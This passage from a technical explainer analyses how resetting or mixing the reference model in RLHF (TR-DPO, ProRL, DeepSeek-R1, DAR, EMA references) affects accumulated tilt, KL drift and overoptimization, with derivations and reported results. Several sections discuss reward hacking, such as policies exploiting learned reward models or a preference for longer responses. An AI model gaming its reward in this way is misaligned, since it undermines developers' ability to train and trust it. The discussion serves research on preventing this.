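The experiments described above used rewards computed on new samples. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) added reference updates to DPO, which fits a policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons. They tested this method, TR-DPO, with both full resets at regular intervals and gradual averaging at every step.

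Reusing the same comparisons after each reset has the same theoretical drawback as reusing a reward model. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. With a fixed reference, an ideal DPO fit reproduces that difference. With two resets, and so three complete fits to the same comparisons, the difference measured from the original model is 3, as though people preferred that response 95% of the time.

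Gorbatovski and colleagues nevertheless expected updating the reference to reduce overoptimization. During DPO training, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often both fall, and the lost probability moves to text unlike anything in the data. As the loss shrinks, so does its curvature, which they think makes this movement hard to reverse. A reset restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem run with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability to such text, and TR-DPO moved less.

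They measured the KL divergence between the original supervised model and the trained Pythia 2.8B models, and had GPT-4 score the responses for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence the methods scored about the same. At higher divergence ordinary DPO's scores began to fall, while TR-DPO moved further from the original model and reached a higher peak score. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not match those scores. As in the summarization experiment, resets gave better quality at a given distance from the starting model, though the scores come from only 150 provocative prompts.

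Direct comparisons were less consistent. On Reddit summaries, with a reset every 512 steps and GPT-4 as the judge, TR-DPO beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0% for the 6.9B model but lost by 45.6% to 42.0% for the 12B model. With Llama 3 8B and a reset every 32 steps, TR-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 18.2% to 27.7% when training started from the base version, but only from 40.3% to 42.8% when it started from the instruction-tuned version. The DPO figures for Llama came from an earlier paper. Its set-up was copied for the TR-DPO runs, but small differences between the two sets of runs could affect the comparison.

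In summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that TR-DPO scored slightly lower than DPO on both Pythia models (45.5% vs. 45.9% and 66.6% vs. 68.0%) and slightly higher on both Qwen models (49.7% vs. 48.5% and 73.4% vs. 71.6%). They suggest that DPO gains less from resets because it has no separate reward model whose sharp maxima the policy could exploit. The results on Llama are hard to reconcile with this explanation, so the benefit of resets for DPO seems to depend on the model, the data and the settings.

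### Resets in long reasoning runs

Developers of reasoning models often use resets to keep a long training run improving. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with automatic checks as rewards. They found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and held back further updates. This may have happened despite a penalty strength of only 0.0001 because they used the K3 estimate, which becomes very large when a response is much rarer under the current policy than under the reference. A reset removes these extreme probability ratios.

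ProRL divided training into eight runs and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, not at a fixed interval. The clearest evidence that resets help comes from the first one. Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when the first run was extended without a reset, but validation scores improved when training continued with the same settings after a reset. However, each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, which could have restored stability on its own.

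In later stages, Liu and colleagues did more than reset the reference. They also added instruction-following data, doubled the number of samples per prompt and extended the maximum response length. In the third run the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so they added a penalty for responses that failed to end properly. Average scores rose by 13.9 points on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles over the whole process, but these gains came from the full training recipe, and part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. Their KL curve was measured from the current reference, so it doesn't show total drift from the starting model.

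According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's developers trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a penalty strength of 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 stages. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This too is a task score, and there was no matching run with a fixed reference to show what the replacements contributed.

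The composition rule does little to predict where such runs end. With GRPO's normalized rewards and the correct KL penalty, one ideal stage at β = 0.001 would multiply the odds of success by at least e^2,000. The first stage's target is already near-certain success on any problem the base model can solve, so 25 more stages would barely change that target. In practice, the number of steps, the learning rate and clipping determine how far the policy moves. The penalty is too weak to prevent reward hacking with or without resets, so the developers have to rely on rewards that are hard to exploit.

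DeepSeek's developers relied on such rewards for reasoning, and avoided learned reward models there because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. They also wanted the final model, R1, to give helpful and harmless answers to general questions, which an automatic check can't score, so they added learned preference rewards. They used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them may lead to reward hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. If the reference was still reset every 400 steps, it changed only once while the preference rewards were in use, at step 1,600.

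## How can the reference be reset without letting the tilt grow indefinitely?

A developer can limit the accumulated tilt by ending training early, but has to know when to stop. With three other methods, the reference keeps moving but the tilt still converges to a finite limit. To compare them, suppose that every stage uses the same reward r and reaches its optimum, so that πk ∝ π0 exp(sk r), with s0 = 0.

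### Raising β

With full resets, sn is the sum of 1/β over the stages. A developer who plans n stages can use nβ in each, which gives n × 1/(nβ) = 1/β, the same tilt as a single stage at β. This holds only if the developer runs exactly n stages, since each extra stage adds another 1/(nβ).

For a run of unknown length, β has to rise fast enough for the sum to converge. If it doubles each time, starting from β, then

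sn = (1/β)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = (2/β)(1 − 2^(−n)),

which never exceeds 2/β. Tripling it gives a limit of 1.5/β.

Raising β in proportion to the stage number still lets s grow without limit. If β is the first stage's value, then after n stages s is (1/β)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), which grows like log n. Starting from β = 1, s passes 5 at stage 83 and 10 at stage 12,367, which may be slow enough in practice. Raising β in proportion to the square of the stage number limits s to about 1.64/β.

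A rising β also makes later stages weak. If β doubles at each stage, the tenth stage has 1/512 of the first stage's tilt, so a reward introduced then would have almost no effect.

### A second penalty toward the base model

The second method keeps β constant and adds a penalty toward the base model with strength λ. The objective of stage k is

E[r] − β KL(π‖πk−1) − λ KL(π‖π0).

Zhu and colleagues combined two penalties in a similar way for image generators. Writing out both divergences and collecting the terms in log π gives

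E[ r + β log πk−1 + λ log π0 ] − (β + λ) E[log π],

and the optimum is

πk ∝ πk−1^(β/(β+λ)) π0^(λ/(β+λ)) exp( r/(β+λ) ).

Substituting πk−1 ∝ π0 exp(sk−1 r) leaves a rule for the tilt alone:

sk = (β sk−1 + 1) / (β + λ).

The tilt stops changing when s = 1/λ. Subtracting both sides from 1/λ shows that each stage multiplies the remaining gap by β/(β+λ), so

sk = (1/λ)( 1 − (β/(β+λ))^k ).

With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the tilt is 0.667, 1.111 and 1.407 after the first three stages and approaches 2. In the running example, the probability of C rises towards a limit of 0.259.

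The policy converges to the optimum of a single stage from the base model at temperature λ, whatever the value of β. This is because once the policy stops changing, it equals its latest checkpoint and the β penalty is zero. A larger β only slows convergence. At λ = 0.5, halving the remaining distance takes fewer than two stages if β = 1 and about 14 if β = 10.

This method also limits total drift when the stages are only approximate. Suppose each stage ends with a policy that scores at least as well on that stage's objective as the checkpoint it started from. At the start of the stage, the β penalty is zero, and at the end it can only lower the score. The quantity E[r] − λ KL(π‖π0) therefore never falls from one stage to the next. Before training it equals the base model's average reward, E0[r], so

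KL(πn‖π0) ≤ ( En[r] − E0[r] ) / λ.

In the running example, the average reward can rise by at most 0.722 before the ideal policy reaches its limit at λ = 0.5. At that limit, the bound on drift is 1.44 and the true drift is 0.917. Raising β gives no comparable guarantee, because the base model doesn't appear in any later objective.

The second penalty also makes the model forget. If the rewards differ and each stage has an error ek, then

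log(πn/π0) = Σ (β/(β+λ))^(n−k) ( rk/(β+λ) + ek ) + constant.

With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a stage's contribution falls to 13% of its original size after five more stages. This decay helps correct a one-off error. If a stage makes a response a million times too rare, one further exact stage reduces the factor to ten thousand, whereas full resets would leave it at a million. But the contribution of an earlier reward fades just as fast. A developer who trains for politeness and then runs five stages on mathematics would lose most of the politeness training unless the later rewards also include politeness.

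Shani and colleagues use this mixed update for multi-turn conversations. They write α for the penalty toward the base model and η for the step size, so the penalty toward the latest policy is 1/η − α. Their step size shrinks as η = 2/(α(t+2)) at iteration t, which makes the penalty toward the latest policy αt/2. This penalty grows in proportion to t, as in the slow schedule above, but here the penalty toward the base model keeps the tilt from growing indefinitely.

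Their main algorithm, MTPO, has no fixed reward. It trains the policy to produce conversations that a preference model favours over the policy's own, so the target moves as the policy improves. They nevertheless prove that the policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no other policy beats once the penalty toward the base model is included. Its divergence from the equilibrium is at most

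32HQ² / (α²(t+1)),

where H is the number of turns and Q bounds the size of the value estimates. With a fixed learned reward, the same kind of update converges to the ordinary single-stage optimum at temperature α.

The experiments do not test the mixed update, because the neural-network version drops the penalty for moving away from the latest policy for the sake of simplicity. In a simulated teaching task, a judge model preferred MTPO's conversations to those of a reward-based version 57% of the time. That result is evidence for training on preferences directly, but it provides little evidence about moving references.

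### Resetting part of the way

In the third method, the reference for the next stage is a mixture of the latest policy and the base model, proportional to

πk^a π0^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1.

Setting a = 0 keeps the base model as the reference, and a = 1 is a full reset. The mixture has a tilt of a·sk, and the next stage adds 1/β, so

sk+1 = a sk + 1/β.

For a below 1, the tilt approaches 1/(β(1−a)), so the effective temperature never falls below β(1−a). With β = 1 and a = 0.5, this minimum temperature is 0.5.

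| Method, starting at β = 1 | s after 1 stage | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resets, constant β | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| Full resets, β = 1, 2, 3, ... | 1 | 1.5 | 1.833 | 2.283 | 2.929 | none |
| Full resets, β doubled each time | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.938 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Second penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.111 | 1.407 | 1.737 | 1.965 | 2 |
| Partial resets, a = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.938 | 1.998 | 2 |

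Partial resets with a = 0.5 match the doubling schedule at every stage, but only because the reward is the same each time. If the rewards differ, doubling β gives the most weight to the first reward, while partial resets give the most weight to the latest.

Partially resetting the reference is equivalent to adding the second penalty. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that a penalty of weight αβ toward the base model plus one of weight (1−α)β toward the latest policy is equivalent to a single penalty of weight β toward the mixture with a = 1 − α. The two objectives differ only by the mixture's normalizer, which does not depend on the policy being trained. The limiting temperature is therefore αβ.

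He and colleagues tested this by adding the second penalty to PPO and training Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give helpful answers. The win rate against the initial model rose from 80.9% with ordinary PPO to 88.4% with two penalties and no clipping, and to 90.4% with two penalties and clipping. However, the weight on the penalty toward the base model was 0.03 in ordinary PPO and 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 in the unclipped version with two penalties. The learning rate and the number of passes over each batch also differed. The gain could come from any of these changes, though they tuned β for both methods.

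The paper's main algorithm, DAR, uses weighted supervised training instead of PPO. Across three tasks, its average win rate against the initial model was 92.4%, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarization, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. The two were almost equal on harmlessness.

DAR also achieved higher reward at a given level of KL, but that comparison measures KL as the weighted mixture of the two divergences. With α = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 10 from the base model and 0.1 from the latest policy would have a weighted KL of only 1.09. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DAR gives a better trade-off between reward and total drift.

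In the most relevant experiment, He and colleagues varied α while keeping β fixed. Lower values of α gave higher scores and longer responses. At α = 0, with no penalty for drifting from the base model, the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them lacked the token that ends a response. We would expect this if removing the limit on drift lets the policy keep exploiting a preference for length, although they did not compare the runs at equal drift.

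### Why averaging weights is different

Many developers move the reference by averaging network weights. Averaging the latest weights with the base model's weights resembles a partial reset, but it matches the mixture exactly only in special cases, such as the softmax-linear policy described earlier, where averaging the weights also averages the scores. In a deep network, the scores are not linear in the weights, so the approximation is reliable only when the two sets of weights are close.

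Mixing models one token at a time adds another error. Suppose two models each give the first tokens a and b a probability of 50%, and their probabilities for everything after a are the same. After b, one gives x a probability of 90% and y 10%, and the other does the reverse. An equal-weight geometric mixture of whole responses lowers the probability of b to 37.5% because the models differ on what follows it, but mixing token by token leaves it at 50%. Shani and colleagues mention that an earlier algorithm, Nash-MD, makes this kind of approximation by interpolating the scores used to compute token probabilities.

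Developers can avoid both errors by keeping the two models separate and subtracting both penalties from the reward. This does not require a third network in memory if the latest policy also generated the batch, because developers can store its log-probabilities during generation.

Unlike a partial reset, which mixes the latest weights with the base model, the usual moving average mixes them with the previous reference. The base model's share therefore shrinks with every update, so the tilt still grows without limit, though more slowly than with full resets.

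Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyse the gap between the current weights and such a reference. They assume that the reward gradient and the curvature of the KL divergence barely change over many steps. If training is stable, the gap then settles at a constant value, but the policy and its reference keep moving together. From their equations, the speed is a fraction

(1−η) / (1−η+c)

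of the speed without a penalty, where η is the share of the old reference that each update keeps, and c is the learning rate times β times the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half speed. With a fixed reference, η = 1 and it comes to a halt. A monitor that showed only the divergence from the moving reference would settle at a constant value in both cases.

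In experiments, the moving reference improved task scores. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on the mathematics test OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% for GRPO with a fixed reference. On seven question-answering tests that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise estimate of the KL penalty raised that average to as much as 42.5%, so the moving reference accounted for less than half of the total gain from 31.2%.

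With this estimate, η = 0.99 worked best among the values tested and beat a fixed reference. Zhang and Ba updated the average every ten steps at this setting, so the base model's share of it halves in about 690 steps. The rewards came from automatic checks, which make a growing tilt less dangerous than a learned reward model would. The task scores also do not measure how far the policy moved.

### The cost of a limit

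A limit on the tilt also limits the reward. In the running example, λ = 0.5 keeps the average reward at or below 0.832, although the maximum is 2. Reaching 1.9 would require λ ≈ 0.22. The condition that Huang and colleagues derive for a fixed reference applies here to λ, regardless of β.

The drawback is greatest on hard prompts. For a pass/fail reward, the limit multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.5, if the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, the success rate never exceeds 6.9%, however many stages follow. Reaching 90% on that prompt requires λ ≈ 0.15, and reaching 90% from a success rate of one in a million requires λ ≈ 0.06.

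When the reward is an imperfect proxy, limiting the tilt may be worth the lost proxy reward, but only if the limit is well chosen. In the earlier example where C contained invented facts, the true reward peaked at a tilt of about 1.2, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.83. With λ = 0.5, the policy would pass the peak and settle at a true reward of 0.056, below the base model's 0.080. The developer can't find the peak from the proxy reward, which keeps rising as the tilt grows.

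A limit on s also doesn't bound the drift by itself, because the policy depends on s times the reward. If the toy rewards were 0, 10 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the same limit of s = 2 would allow a drift of about 4.6 instead of 0.917. For rewards with range R, the earlier reward-range bound becomes R²/(8λ²), so λ must be chosen relative to R. With R = 2, λ = 1 guarantees a drift of at most 0.5.

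If the reward has no upper bound, a stage may have no optimum. In the earlier case with base density exp(−y) and reward y, an optimum exists only while the tilt s is below 1. With β = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the tilt is 0.5 after the first stage and 0.875 after the second, and the third stage has no optimum. Any λ above 1 avoids this, and at λ = 1.25 the average of y approaches 5 over successive stages.

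The scale can also change during training. DAR divides its advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, so a given λ permits more tilt per unit of raw reward when rewards vary less. The three-task experiments used α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, which give a limiting temperature of 0.005. At that limit, an advantage of one standard deviation would multiply a response's odds by e^200, so the limit constrains the policy very little. DAR also caps the weight of each training example at 20, and near the start of training an advantage of only 0.15 standard deviations reaches that cap. The cap and the length of training probably restrained the policy more than the limiting temperature did.
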